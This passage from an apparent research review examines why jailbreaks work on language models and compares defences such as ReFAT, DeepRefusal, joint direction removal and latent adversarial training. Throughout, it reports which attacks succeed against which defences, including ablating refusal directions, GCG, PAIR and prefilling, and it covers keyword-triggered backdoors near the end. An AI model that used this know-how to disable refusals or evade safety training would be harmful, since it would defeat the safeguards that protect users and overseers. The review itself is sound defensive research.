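| Failed attempt, either family | (5, 0, 0) | 5 | Refusal |
| Successful attempt, family A | (5, 2, 0) | 3 | Harmful answer |
| Successful attempt, family B | (5, 0, 2) | 3 | Harmful answer |

The successful jailbreaks shift the activation by (−2, 2, 0) in family A and (−2, 0, 2) in family B. The cosine similarity between these shifts is 0.5, in the middle of the range that Ball and colleagues measured. Resetting r to 7 raises the total to 5 for both families, so the model refuses again, as in the experiment by Yu and colleagues. Subtracting family A's shift from a successful jailbreak in family B also restores refusal. But a probe trained on family A learns to use a, which is 0 in every attempt from family B, so it predicts failure every time and is right for only half of a balanced test set.

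So the published findings don't contradict each other, although the toy model can't show that real models work this way. In the toy model, holding r at 7 stops every jailbreak in the table, but an attacker who raises a to 4 brings the total down to 3 and gets through. This suggests that closing the shared weakness makes both families harder to use, but a stronger attack can still exploit the family-specific weaknesses.

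Differences between models may also explain part of the disagreement. The clearest exception in Kirch and colleagues' experiments was a Mistral model without explicit safety training, on which all types of probe did consistently better with held-out jailbreak methods. The models Ball and colleagues studied were also easy to jailbreak. On one, 11 of the 13 selected jailbreak types succeeded on more than 65% of requests. Safety training might leave a more varied set of weaknesses, but testing this would require comparing the same model before and after the training.

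### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

The subtraction used to find the "refusal direction" captures any consistent difference between harmful and harmless requests, so the direction may not represent refusal. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that it might represent harm or danger instead. If recognizing harm and deciding to refuse are separate processes, two jailbreaks could lower the same score for different reasons.

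*HARC* (2026) measures the refusal and harmfulness signals separately and reports a different pattern for each of three attacks while the model reads the prompt. DAN lowered the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal intact. PAIR did roughly the reverse, making the request look harmless while the refusal signal was active. CodeAttack lowered both, so its prompts looked much like harmless ones. For DAN and PAIR, both signals returned strongly once the model began to answer, but too late to change the course of the answer.

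PAIR is also one of the four attacks that Yu and colleagues found to work against the refusal direction. The results may be consistent if their refusal direction mostly reflects harmfulness. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) describes related work from 2025 that measured harmfulness at the tokens of the request and refusal at the tokens after it. In that work, some jailbreaks weakened refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful. Training a model to refuse whenever it detects harm could help against those jailbreaks, but it would do little against one that prevents the model from detecting the harm.

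### More than one refusal direction

Even the narrower signal of refusal may have several parts. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for directions with gradient descent instead of subtracting averages. Adding a direction more strongly had to increase refusal, while ablating it had to make the model answer harmful requests and leave its answers to harmless ones unchanged.

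They found whole sets of such directions, which they call concept cones. A cone with N dimensions contains every combination of N perpendicular directions b₁, …, b_N with weights that are not negative and not all zero:

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λᵢ ≥ 0

The researchers sampled 256 directions from each cone and tested how well ablating them bypassed refusal. All the models, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, had cones with up to five dimensions. The weakest directions became less effective as the number of dimensions grew, and did so faster in smaller models.

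Perpendicular directions can still belong to the same mechanism. If a later layer reads one direction and writes to another, ablating the first also weakens the second. Wollschläger and colleagues saw this effect, so they adopted a stricter test called representational independence. Two directions pass if ablating either one leaves the activations' cosine similarity to the other unchanged at every layer. They found several directions that passed or nearly passed and still controlled refusal, though each new one tended to be less effective than the last.

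In a Gemma model with two billion parameters, ablating more of these independent directions together steadily increased the attack success rate. With four or more, the rate exceeded that from ablating the standard refusal direction. Ablating several standard directions from different layers didn't produce this gain, which suggests that the independent directions contribute different things to refusal. Ablating any one of them alone already defeats some refusals, so they don't fully back one another up.

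Text can weaken at least one of the independent directions. The researchers used GCG to search for suffixes that would both draw out a harmful answer and weaken the first independent direction. The suffixes weakened it substantially and succeeded 36% of the time, about as often as ablating the direction. Since the search also rewarded harmful answers directly, the suffixes may have exploited other weaknesses as well. The search for directions was also biased, because it used the same target answers for every direction, and the harmful ones came from ablating the standard refusal direction. Different targets might reveal further mechanisms.

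### Changed paths through the network

A jailbreak might also leave refusal signals in place but change how the model uses them. *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (Wagle, Uddin and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. An attribution graph maps the features active in a model during one prompt and estimates how they influence each other. The researchers compared the graphs for 30 pairs of prompts, each with one harmless prompt and one attack.

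The researchers measured how much the 20 strongest paths in the harmless prompt's graph changed under attack. Larger changes were associated with greater attack success (correlation 0.46, 95% interval 0.19 to 0.72), but the number of weakened features had no significant relationship with success. The researchers infer that successful jailbreaks bypass safety features instead of switching them off.

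This evidence is weak because only four attacks succeeded. Three of them were of one type, which moves from a harmless topic to a harmful one, and all 16 attempts of the five other named types failed. The study therefore can't compare how different types succeed. When the researchers tried 500 more pairs with unrelated topics, the graphs shared no paths and the measure was zero for every pair.

Wagle and colleagues also switched off the three features that each successful attack had activated most strongly, but the model refused in none of the four cases. This is compatible with Yu and colleagues restoring refusal through one direction, because they put back a signal that jailbreaks weaken, whereas Wagle and colleagues removed a few of the features that jailbreaks add. Defenders may find it easier to protect the common signal than to remove everything an attack adds.

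### Directions that avoid refusal without hiding harm

Chen, Liu and Cao (2026), in *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable*, approached the question from theory. They consider small changes to the vectors that represent the prompt at the model's input. Let g be the gradient of the model's preference for answering over refusing, so that moving the input along g increases the preference fastest. Let U be the set of directions that change how harmful the model takes the request to be. A refusal-escape direction is what remains of g after removing the part that lies in U:

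R = g − P_U g

Here P_U g is the part of g within U. Suppose an input has only two numbers, g is (2, 1), and only the first number affects perceived harmfulness. Then R is (0, 1), and an attacker can make an answer more likely by raising the second number without changing how harmful the request seems. If refusal depended only on perceived harmfulness, R would be zero.

Chen and colleagues proved that removing these escape directions completely can conflict with being helpful. The proof assumes that the relevant parts of the network behave as analytic functions, whose values in one small region determine their values throughout any connected region containing it. If cancelling every escape direction around harmful requests requires the attention and feed-forward layers to act in a particular way, their behaviour around harmless requests is fixed too. When helpful answers require different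 behaviour there, no setting of the weights can achieve both. The theorem covers only exact removal, so training may still make the escape directions too small to be much use to an attacker.

The experiments covered five models and five attack methods, with 100 pairs of refused requests and successful jailbreaks for each combination. The researchers moved the input gradually from the plain request to the jailbreak. Many inputs produced a harmful answer within the first 5% of the way. Along the whole path, refusal-escape directions accounted for nearly all of the local change from refusing to answering. That share would often be high anyway, because the researchers represented perceived harm by a single direction in a very large input space, and removing one direction would often leave most of the local change intact.

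They also traced the escape directions back to parts of the network. Across models and attacks, the most consistent contribution came from what they call the terminal source, the part of the final choice between answering and refusing that perceived harm doesn't explain. Different attack methods appear to share this weakness. But the researchers recomputed the directions for every pair of prompts, so the attacks may share a source without sharing a direction. A developer who trains against one fixed direction could then miss many jailbreaks that exploit the same source.

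## Does training without the refusal direction protect against other attacks?

Yu and colleagues found that four kinds of jailbreak lower the score along the refusal direction, and they used this result to design refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT). ReFAT removes the direction from the model's activations on harmful requests and trains the model to refuse anyway. The training data contain no jailbreaks. If jailbreaks succeed less often after ReFAT, and ordinary safety training on the same data doesn't have the same effect, then training against a change in the activations also protects against attacks written as text.

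### How ReFAT works

Yu and colleagues trained on 5,000 harmful requests with refusals and 5,000 harmless ones with helpful answers, plus 150 harmless requests that sound dangerous, to limit over-refusal. Training repeats these steps:

1. Every four steps, recompute the refusal direction at each layer from a fresh sample of requests.
2. With probability p, remove the direction from the activations on the current harmful requests, in roughly the last three quarters of the layers. Leave the harmless requests alone.
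3. Measure how probable the model makes the refusals and the helpful answers.
4. Adjust the weights to make both more probable.

The loss has one term for harmful requests without the direction, one for harmful requests with it, and one for harmless requests:

L(θ) = −p · E_harmful[log P(y | x, H(x) − R)] − (1 − p) · E_harmful[log P(y | x, H(x))] − E_harmless[log P(y | x, H(x))]

Here x is a request, y is the correct response, P is the probability that the model gives that response, H(x) is the model's activations, and R is the set of refusal directions that the training removes. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request with probability 0.9 normally, but only 0.1 without the refusal direction. In ordinary safety training, where p = 0, the loss on this request is −log 0.9, or about 0.11, so the model has little left to learn from it. With p = 0.5, the loss is about 1.20, nearly all of it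 from the term without the direction. Yu and colleagues tried values of p from 0.25 to 1 and found that 0.5 best balanced refusing plain requests and refusing jailbreaks.

Yu and colleagues checked whether removing the refusal direction is a good substitute for an attacker's search by comparing it with 99 random directions of the same length. They found that refusal directions from the last few layers were among the most damaging to refusal. This is a weak test, because a random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions rarely has much effect. A search guided by gradients might find something far more damaging.

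After training, the model runs with nothing removed. To test it under ablation, Yu and colleagues reset the score along the refusal direction to its average for harmless requests, because setting it to zero had made some models perform worse in early trials. In the toy model from the first section, removing the direction turns the harmful activation (4, 6) into (−0.32, 0.24), while resetting the score gives (0.88, 1.84). The test is therefore close, but not identical, to the ablation used in training.

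### Results on three models

Yu and colleagues tested ReFAT on 400 harmful requests and averaged the verdicts of three graders. They compared it with safety training on the same data and with three kinds of adversarial training. R2D2 trains the model on attack texts generated by GCG, continuous adversarial training (CAT) perturbs the vectors that represent the input tokens, and latent adversarial training (LAT) searches for changes to the activations that make the model behave harmfully. The table gives attack success rates and, in the last column, the percentage of 100 harmless but dangerous-sounding requests that the model answered.

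| Model and training | Ablation | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | Human-written | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, no further training | 53.3 | 27.1 | 29.9 | 2.1 | 7.1 | 97.2 |
| Safety training | 50.8 | 28.3 | 29.1 | 1.5 | 7.2 | 96.4 |
| R2D2 | 43.9 | 22.5 | 19.4 | 1.3 | 6.3 | 90.2 |
| CAT | 36.5 | 11.8 | 16.1 | 0.8 | 8.0 | 96.6 |
| LAT | 45.0 | 9.1 | 20.7 | 0.1 | 6.3 | 98.0 |
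| ReFAT | 10.4 | 13.3 | 11.5 | 0.9 | 5.5 | 97.6 |
| Mistral-7B, no further training | 85.6 | 63.5 | 69.7 | 77.4 | 72.9 | 92.4 |
| Safety training | 70.0 | 57.5 | 43.4 | 50.1 | 15.3 | 88.4 |
| R2D2 | 44.6 | 22.7 | 39.5 | 27.4 | 19.2 | 80.0 |
| CAT | 67.2 | 19.9 | 45.7 | 32.4 | 10.1 | 83.6 |
| ReFAT | 21.1 | 16.6 | 21.8 | 28.5 | 6.5 | 88.4 |
| Gemma-7B, no further training | 92.8 | 61.4 | 38.4 | 13.0 | 26.2 | 89.2 |
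| Safety training | 44.2 | 54.7 | 29.5 | 11.8 | 9.9 | 88.4 |
| CAT | 64.4 | 14.9 | 14.8 | 9.1 | 9.4 | 87.9 |
| ReFAT | 18.8 | 11.6 | 8.8 | 6.5 | 9.9 | 88.7 |

ReFAT is best compared with safety training, because the two differ only in whether they remove the refusal direction. Safety training hardly helped against GCG on any of the three models, while ReFAT cut GCG's success rate by at least half on all of them. On Llama-3-8B, PAIR succeeded less than half as often after ReFAT as after safety training, and on Mistral-7B about half as often. But on Gemma-7B, safety training reduced the success of human-written jailbreaks just as much as ReFAT did. On plain harmful requests, Llama-3-8B did slightly worse after ReFAT than after safety training, giving harmful answers to 7.6% of requests instead of 4.9%.

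LAT protected Llama-3-8B against GCG better than ReFAT did, but attacks that ablated the refusal direction still succeeded 45.0% of the time. A model can therefore become much harder to attack with GCG while still depending heavily on the refusal direction. Small differences between the methods mean little here, because Yu and colleagues tuned ReFAT's settings but used the published defaults for R2D2 and CAT, and for LAT they tested only a model that its developers had released.

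ReFAT's advantage in compute is clearer. Each weight update takes about 1.5 forward passes through the model and one backward pass, compared with 11 of each for CAT and LAT. R2D2 needs 2,566 forward passes because it keeps improving its attack texts. ReFAT also added almost no over-refusal beyond what safety training caused. The retrained models refused at most six of 5,700 harmless exam questions.

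### Were the text attacks really held out?

ReFAT trains the model with its refusal direction removed, so the fall in ablation's success rate on Llama-3-8B from 53.3% to 10.4% mainly shows that the model learned to resist the attack it was trained on. Training did not include GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN or the human-written jailbreaks, so they are held-out families if attacks are grouped by method. ReFAT generalized to most of them.

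The four attacks are only variants if they are grouped by the internal weakness they exploit. Yu and colleagues had already used the same four to show that jailbreaks lower the refusal score. The results show that training against a direct change in the activations can also protect against texts that cause a similar change. They are much weaker evidence of protection against jailbreaks that leave the refusal score unchanged, and Yu and colleagues didn't include a family of attacks chosen for that property.

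Protection was uneven even within this group. On Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B, ReFAT reduced the success rates of GCG and ablation by about the same proportion. On Llama-3-8B, it cut ablation's success rate by about 80% but GCG's by only half, which suggests that GCG can also bypass this model's refusals in ways other than removing the refusal direction.

Yu and colleagues report that many of the GCG jailbreaks that still worked on the retrained Llama model drew answers in another language, such as Italian, or in very colloquial English. The harmless requests used to compute the refusal direction were in ordinary written English, so the direction may have missed some signals of harm in other kinds of language. Yu and colleagues suggest computing it from more varied requests. They give examples of these failures but no rates, so it's unclear how much of the remaining 13.3% these cases explain.

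### Removing the direction at random

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, developed a related method called DeepRefusal. They compute one refusal direction before training, choosing the candidate that best switches refusal on and off, and use it at every layer. During training, the direction disappears from random layers and random tokens:

h′ = h − Q · M · (r̂ · h) r̂

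Here h is the activation at one layer and token, and r̂ is the refusal direction scaled to length 1. Q is drawn once for each layer, and M once for each token within that layer. Each is 1 with probability 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Any given activation therefore loses the direction about a quarter of the time, and the model trains with the direction missing from many different combinations of layers and tokens.

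DeepRefusal adds a second kind of training example, in which the answer already contains the first 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful response and the model has to switch to a refusal. This prepares it for prefilling, an attack that makes the model continue an answer that has already begun to comply. Xie and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B with and without each component, so the effect of removing the direction can be measured separately. The table gives attack success rates; the GCG figures come from only 100 requests.

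| Training of Llama-3-8B | Ablation | GCG | CodeAttack | Prefilling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training | 83.5 | 62.0 | 58.8 | 82.7 |
| With harmful openings only | 77.7 | 50.0 | 46.7 | 3.0 |
| With direction removal only | 0.0 | 50.0 | 5.2 | 83.7 |
| With both (DeepRefusal) | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| With both, direction recomputed during training | 75.8 | 14.0 | 7.5 | 76.2 |
| With both, a separate direction for each layer | 77.4 | 68.0 | 6.7 | 0.4 |

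Removing the refusal direction during training gave strong protection against CodeAttack, a text attack absent from training, but none against prefilling. Against GCG, each component alone did little, but the two together nearly eliminated it. So DeepRefusal's results on text attacks can't be credited to removing the refusal direction alone. CodeAttack also resembles the training in one way, because *HARC* found that it lowers the refusal signal.

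DeepRefusal didn't protect every model against CodeAttack. It reduced the attack's success rate from 89.6% to zero on Gemma-7B, but on Mistral-7B the attack still succeeded 73.5% of the time, only slightly less than the 77.5% after ordinary safety training. DeepRefusal did stop nearly all human-written jailbreaks and most GCG attacks on Mistral-7B.

Harmful requests in other languages were less of a problem after training than ReFAT's failures suggest. Xie and colleagues tested 440 harmful requests in French, Chinese, Tamil, Marathi and Malayalam, using translations from an existing benchmark. On Llama-3-8B, between 20% and 29% drew harmful answers before training and fewer than 1% afterwards. On Mistral-7B, the rates after training were between 3% and 6%. These translations were fixed, though, and an attack such as GCG would be a harder test because it can search for wording that makes a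 particular model change language and comply.

The comparison between fixed and recomputed directions seems to contradict Yu and colleagues, who recompute the direction to account for changes in the model during training. Xie and colleagues found that directions computed during training were unstable and often no longer controlled refusal. Removing such a direction doesn't simulate a jailbreak, so the model learns little from it. Yet the recomputed version failed against prefilling 76.2% of the time, while the other versions trained on harmful openings failed at most 3% of the time. Something besides the choice of direction may have gone wrong in that run.

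Removing the direction more often during training protects the model better but makes it refuse more harmless requests. With harmful openings in the training data, raising the probability of removal from 0 to 0.5 lowered GCG's success on Llama-3-8B from 50% to 2%, while refusals of 200 harmless requests rose from 20.0% to 28.5%. Raising it to 1 added little protection and increased those refusals to 49.5%. Ablation succeeded 73.5% of the time at a probability of 0.3 but only 3.3% at 0.5, so a developer who stopped at 0.3 would have gained real protection against text attacks but almost none against ablation.

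### What other researchers found

*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) retested DeepRefusal on five models with six text attacks. Coalson and Hong left out ReFAT because it had no official code and they couldn't reliably reproduce its results. The GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN attacks searched for jailbreaks directly against each retrained model, so this tests adaptive attackers better than a fixed collection of prompts would.

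DeepRefusal reduced the average attack success rate from about 28% to 3.3%, so it does protect against text attacks, at least those of this strength. LAT did somewhat better, at 2.1%. Yu and colleagues had reported that ReFAT defended better than LAT against PAIR, but that advantage didn't reappear. On a Gemma 2 model with nine billion parameters, DeepRefusal reduced PAIR's success rate only from 32.0% to 26.0%, though it stopped another of the six attacks completely.

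DeepRefusal also failed more often as the number of attempts grew. Coalson and Hong ran an attack that keeps trying random variations of a request. Against Llama-2-7B trained with DeepRefusal, the attack succeeded on 11.7% of requests after 1,200 tries and 24.0% after 7,200. Both rates are still far below the 98% it reached against the model without further training.

The retest found more over-refusal. After DeepRefusal training, Llama-3-8B answered 70% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, down from 98%, and a small Gemma 2 model answered only 34%, also down from 98%. These figures are rough because each model was tested on 50 requests, but the drops are well beyond what chance would explain.

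Ablation was also more effective than Xie and colleagues had reported. On Llama-3-8B, it succeeded 16.0% of the time when Coalson and Hong found the direction by subtracting averages, and 37.5% when they used the gradient search of Wollschläger and colleagues. Xie and colleagues had measured 0.2% with the first method and 1.3% or less with several other ways of constructing a direction. An attacker with access to the weights can choose whichever search works best.

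ReFAT fared worse in an outside test. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, wrote their own version of it and trained eight models with between 1 and 14 billion parameters. They then computed the refusal direction in each retrained model, tried it at every layer and permanently edited the weights to remove the most damaging version. After this attack, the average harmfulness of the answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.64 with ReFAT and 0.46 with no defence. ReFAT did lower the score on one seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, but only from 0.80 to 0.73, and the three best of 100 other settings lowered it no further than about 0.60.

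Brugere and colleagues' poor results for ReFAT don't clearly contradict the original tests. They were promoting a rival defence, and a mistake in their version of ReFAT would produce the same results. They also used a different attack, removing a single direction throughout the model, whereas Yu and colleagues disturbed each layer along its own direction in both training and testing. In DeepRefusal's experiments, removing one well-chosen direction succeeded 77.4% of the time against a model trained with a separate direction for each layer. ReFAT may have the same weakness, in which case it would protect against only one way of ablating.

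Other defences against ablation have had similar problems. ART trains a model against removal of the refusal direction at the layer where removal does the most damage. In its own evaluation, *Fool's Gold* (2026) reports that 49% to 68% of attacks still got past ART when they used a different form of ablation.

The rival defence, INSEP, instead trains the model until harmful and harmless requests have almost the same average score along the refusal direction, so an attacker who subtracts averages finds very little. Brugere and colleagues report an average harm of 0.08 under the same attack. In the model they examined most closely, another direction still separated the two kinds of request almost perfectly, but removing that direction didn't stop refusals either. They didn't test an attacker who searches the defended model for a new direction with gradients, and prefilling was their only attack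 that doesn't edit the weights. These results therefore provide little evidence about how well INSEP resists jailbreaks in general.

### An example with two features

A very small model makes it easier to see why the same kind of training produces such different results. Suppose a harmful request has the activation (3, 1). The model multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and refuses if the sum is greater than 2. Before adversarial training, its weights are (1, 0), so the sum is 3 and the model refuses. Removing the first feature lowers the sum to 0, and the model complies.

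A developer now trains the model to refuse with and without the first feature. The weights (1, 2.5) and (0, 2.5) both achieve this. The table shows the sum for each set of weights, and the model refuses wherever the sum is greater than 2.

| Weights | Nothing removed | First feature removed | Second feature removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), before training | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
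| (1, 2.5) | 5.5 | 2.5 | 3 | 0 |
| (0, 2.5) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |

With the weights (1, 2.5), the model can now refuse using either feature alone, whereas with (0, 2.5) it depends on the second feature instead of the first. A jailbreak that lowers the second feature from 1 to 0.2 leaves sums of 3.5 and 0.5, so it fails against the first set of weights and succeeds against the second. A test that removes only the first feature, as the training did, can't distinguish the defence from the patch. With either set of weights, the model doesn't refuse when both features are removed.

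The loss is slightly lower for the safer weights, because half of the training examples keep both features and a larger sum makes refusal more likely. This difference shrinks as the second weight grows. If the second weight reaches 8, the sum with both features kept is 8 or 11, and both are so far above 2 that the loss is almost the same.

Training on harmless examples can even weaken the backup. Suppose a harmless request sounds dangerous and has the activation (2.5, 0). The model wrongly refuses it with weights (1, 2.5), which give a sum of 2.5, but answers it with weights (0, 2.5), which give 0. Training against over-refusal would therefore lower the first weight, and lowering it far enough would remove the backup. Whether the result is a general defence or a patch thus depends on the features the model starts with and the harmless examples it has to answer, as well as on the loss.

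In some of DeepRefusal's results, the training seems to have moved the model's weak point rather than removed it. When Xie and colleagues removed the original model's refusal direction from the retrained Llama-2-7B, the attack never succeeded. When they recomputed the direction in the retrained model and removed that instead, the attack succeeded 36.9% of the time. On Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B, removing the recomputed direction worked no better than removing the original one, as one would expect if those models had gained a backup mechanism for refusal.

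Larger models may already have several features that support refusal. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) found that removing one direction suppressed refusal in the smaller Qwen3 models, but was not enough in those with at least eight billion parameters. The attack success rate rose as the researchers removed three and then five directions. If a model still refuses without one direction, training with only that direction removed teaches it little, so a developer would have to remove several at once for the training to have much effect.

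### Removing several directions together

Coalson and Hong designed a training method with ten rounds. In each round, they searched for a direction whose removal disabled refusal in the current model, removed it along with all the directions from earlier rounds, and trained the model to refuse without any of them. For comparison, they trained a second version in which each round removed only the newest direction.

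When the researchers removed all ten directions from the finished Llama-3-8B models, the attack success rate was 1% for the version trained with the directions removed together and 97% for the version trained with them removed one at a time. Both versions had several directions that could trigger refusal when added to harmless requests. But when training removes one feature at a time, the model can still rely on features that are no longer being removed. The same happens in the two-feature example, where a model that loses the first feature in one round and the second in the next never has to learn a third.

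Joint removal also helped against text attacks. On a small Gemma 2 model, the average success rate of four attacks was about a fifth of what it was with single removal. Across all five models and six attacks, the average was 1.6%, about half of DeepRefusal's, and the models answered more harmless requests. The difference from LAT's 2.1% could be due to chance. Measurements inside Llama-3-8B suggest that the attacks failed because none of them suppressed all five directions. AutoDAN and PAIR more than halved the activity of the first two, but weakened the next three by only 25% to 45%.

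The protection still has gaps. A new gradient search on the finished Llama-3-8B model found a direction whose ablation succeeded 17.0% of the time, so ten rounds had not eliminated all the directions an attacker could exploit. FlipAttack succeeded 21.5% of the time on the larger Gemma 2 model, although DeepRefusal and LAT both stopped it on that model. Prefilling succeeded at least 83.5% of the time on Llama-3-8B, even though removing all ten trained directions had almost no effect on that model. Xie and colleagues had seen nearly the same rate, 83.7%, when they removed the refusal direction but left harmful openings out of the training.

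## Can a model be prepared for attacks nobody has named?

Coalson and Hong had to find ten directions before they could train a model to refuse without them. Prefilling still got past that model most of the time. Latent adversarial training trains the model against whatever limited change to its activations an algorithm can find, so it doesn't need a known weakness to start from. The hope is that this also covers attack families nobody has described yet.

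### From proposal to algorithm

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, credit the idea to posts by Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger in 2019 and Adam Jermyn in 2022. Hubinger wrote about relaxed adversarial training. Jermyn explains in *Latent Adversarial Training* (2022) that this method needs only general evidence that the model could fail, rather than a specific input that makes it fail.

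Jermyn's example is a model that misbehaves only when its input contains the solution to a very hard cryptographic problem. Nobody can write that input, so ordinary adversarial training can't trigger the behaviour. But if some activation inside the network switches the behaviour on, a program that edits activations only has to find that activation and change it. Jermyn called this program the Surgeon and the model in training the Agent.

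Without limits, the Surgeon would always win, because it could push the final layer straight towards forbidden words. The Agent would learn nothing useful from that. Jermyn therefore proposed barring the Surgeon from the last few layers, limiting it to perhaps 10% of the activations in a layer, and capping the size of each change.

A commenter objected that such a cap could protect the switch. If the switch needs a very large activation, the Surgeon would have to produce it through many small changes earlier in the network, which might be as hard as solving the cryptographic problem. The commenter suggested limiting the total size of the changes instead, so that the Surgeon could make a few large changes or many small ones. Later algorithms set this kind of limit on the length of the whole disturbance.

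Another reader asked whether the training would just make the Agent's internals harder to search. Jermyn agreed that it encourages this, but hoped the Agent would become robust instead. The concern resembles gradient masking in image classifiers, where a search for attacks fails although the weakness remains.

### Untargeted and targeted attackers

Casper and colleagues wrote the objective with the lower part of the model, f, and the upper part, g:

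min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(f(x) + δ), y) ]

This is the contest that Mądry and colleagues described, except that the disturbance δ is added to the activations instead of the input. The length of δ is at most ε. The attack is untargeted, because its only aim is to make the correct response y less likely.

The toy model from the first section shows how the search works. Suppose the model refuses whenever the score is above 4.5. A harmful request at (4, 6) scores 7.2. With a limit of 3 and steps of length 1, the attacker moves to (3.4, 5.2), then (2.8, 4.4), then (2.2, 3.6), where the score is 4.2 and the model complies. Another step would exceed the limit, so the search stays there. The developer then trains the model to refuse at that point too, for example by lowering the cut-off to 3.2. The harmless requests, which score 2.2 and 1.8, still get answers.

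Sheshadri and colleagues used a targeted attacker, which steers the model towards a particular harmful answer ỹ:

min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ)

For jailbreaks, the attacker minimizes −log P(ỹ) − log(1 − P(y)), where y is a refusal and ỹ is a harmful reply. The developer minimizes the same expression with y and ỹ swapped, plus a term that preserves the model's behaviour on harmless requests.

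The two attackers may choose different disturbances. Suppose disturbance A leaves a 10% chance of refusal and a 1% chance of the harmful answer, with nonsense the rest of the time. Disturbance B leaves a 20% chance of refusal and an 80% chance of the harmful answer. The untargeted attacker chooses A because it gives a higher loss on the refusal, 2.30 compared with 1.61 for B. The targeted attacker chooses B because it gives a lower loss on that attacker's objective, 0.45 compared with 4.71 for A. Training against A teaches the model to avoid nonsense, but a jailbreak produces harmful answers.

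In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026), the attacker takes 16 gradient steps to find disturbances of length below 6.0, applied to the input vectors and to layers 8, 16 and 24. The developer then makes four weight updates against those disturbances before the attacker searches again. Sheshadri and colleagues disturbed four evenly spaced layers, each with its own limit, and only at the tokens of the request.

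### Held-out attacks and hidden triggers

Casper and colleagues tested untargeted training on failures that the training had not included. Some were held-out attacks, and others were backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a particular trigger in the input. The researchers planted eight backdoors in each model and then fine-tuned it on clean data. During fine-tuning they disturbed the input or the activations, or disturbed the activations at random.

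The image classification experiments used 18 held-out attacks from Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues' version of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, and measured the trade-off between accuracy on unchanged images and accuracy under attack as an area under a curve. Latent training improved this area 68% more than training on disturbed images did. It had the same advantage in removing backdoors triggered by a patch pasted into the image, but only a 1.5% advantage when the trigger was a natural feature of the picture.

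The gains on text were much smaller. On Ziegler and colleagues' injury-detection task, latent training did 1.1% better against attacks written by people and 1.0% better at removing backdoors. In two further experiments, the researchers planted the same eight backdoors in a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model but used different fine-tuning datasets. Disturbing the activations removed the backdoors better with one dataset, while disturbing the input vectors worked better with the other.

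Most image classifiers became less robust to the held-out attacks after training on disturbed inputs, although Kaufmann and colleagues had found that such training can help. In the Llama model, all three kinds of disturbance, including the random ones, strengthened a backdoor under some settings and stopping times, much as adversarial training had done in the sleeper agents study. A developer who doesn't know the backdoor's trigger can't measure this effect, so they can't choose a stopping time that avoids it.

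Casper and colleagues didn't test jailbreaks. They also found latent training less predictable than ordinary adversarial training. It was sensitive to the choice of layer, and they had no principled way to choose ε, the limit on the length of a disturbance, because that length has no clear meaning.

### Six attacks on two Llama models

To defend against jailbreaks, Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B chat models on harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. The training data included no jailbreaks. Their full method combined safety training with disturbances to both the input vectors and the deeper activations. They tested the models on plain requests, PAIR, prefilling, GCG, AutoPrompt (an earlier gradient-guided search for text), and GCG combined with many-shot jailbreaking (which uses very long prompts). The table gives attack success rates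 on Llama-3-8B, as judged by the StrongReject grader.

| Training of Llama-3-8B | Plain requests | PAIR | Prefilling | AutoPrompt | GCG | Many-shot with GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 8.6 | 8.9 | 48.8 | 15.1 | 19.7 | 16.5 |
| Safety training | 0.0 | 14.3 | 13.5 | 1.0 | 3.9 | 3.3 |
| With latent adversarial training | 0.0 | 3.3 | 6.8 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 |

Safety training alone stopped most of these attacks, apart from PAIR. Latent training cut the number that still succeeded by at least half, but it lowered the score on a general knowledge test by 2.6 percentage points.

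On Llama-2-7B, the full method matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure. R2D2 needed 6,558 times as many passes through the model as safety training, while the full method needed only nine times as many. The deeper disturbances may have contributed little to this result, though. Disturbing only the input vectors reduced PAIR's success rate from 17.7% to 3.0% and prefilling's from 27.7% to 4.3%, with the same number of passes as the full method. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't report results for that simpler version on Llama-3-8B.

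On Llama-3-8B, untargeted training did about as well as targeted training or slightly worse against most attacks, but much worse against prefilling and GCG. Knowing what a harmful answer looks like therefore improved the defence, even though the developer knew nothing about the attacks.

All these rates depend on the grader. On the untrained Llama-3-8B, StrongReject counted 8.9% of PAIR's attempts as successes, while the HarmBench grader counted 54.0%. The ranking of the defences stayed similar. Sheshadri and colleagues checked some answers by hand and estimated that, in some cases, most of the successes StrongReject counted were false alarms.

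Finally, they tried to jailbreak the retrained Llama-3-8B by hand. They found it relatively difficult, but some of their prompts worked. They give no success rate, so this shows only that the low figures in the table don't cover everything a person might try.

### Removing a backdoor without its trigger

The same researchers tried to remove backdoors from five language models that other researchers had trained to answer harmful requests whenever a secret keyword appeared. They fine-tuned the models to prefer harmless answers over harmful ones, with and without latent training, and never used the keyword. A separate model then scored the answers, giving safer ones higher scores.

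On four of the models, fine-tuning alone left scores between −8.7 and −1.3 when the keyword was present. Adding latent training raised them to between 0.0 and 2.8. These models scored around 4 without the keyword, so it apparently still had some effect. On the fifth model, fine-tuning alone strengthened the backdoor, and latent training again removed most of it.

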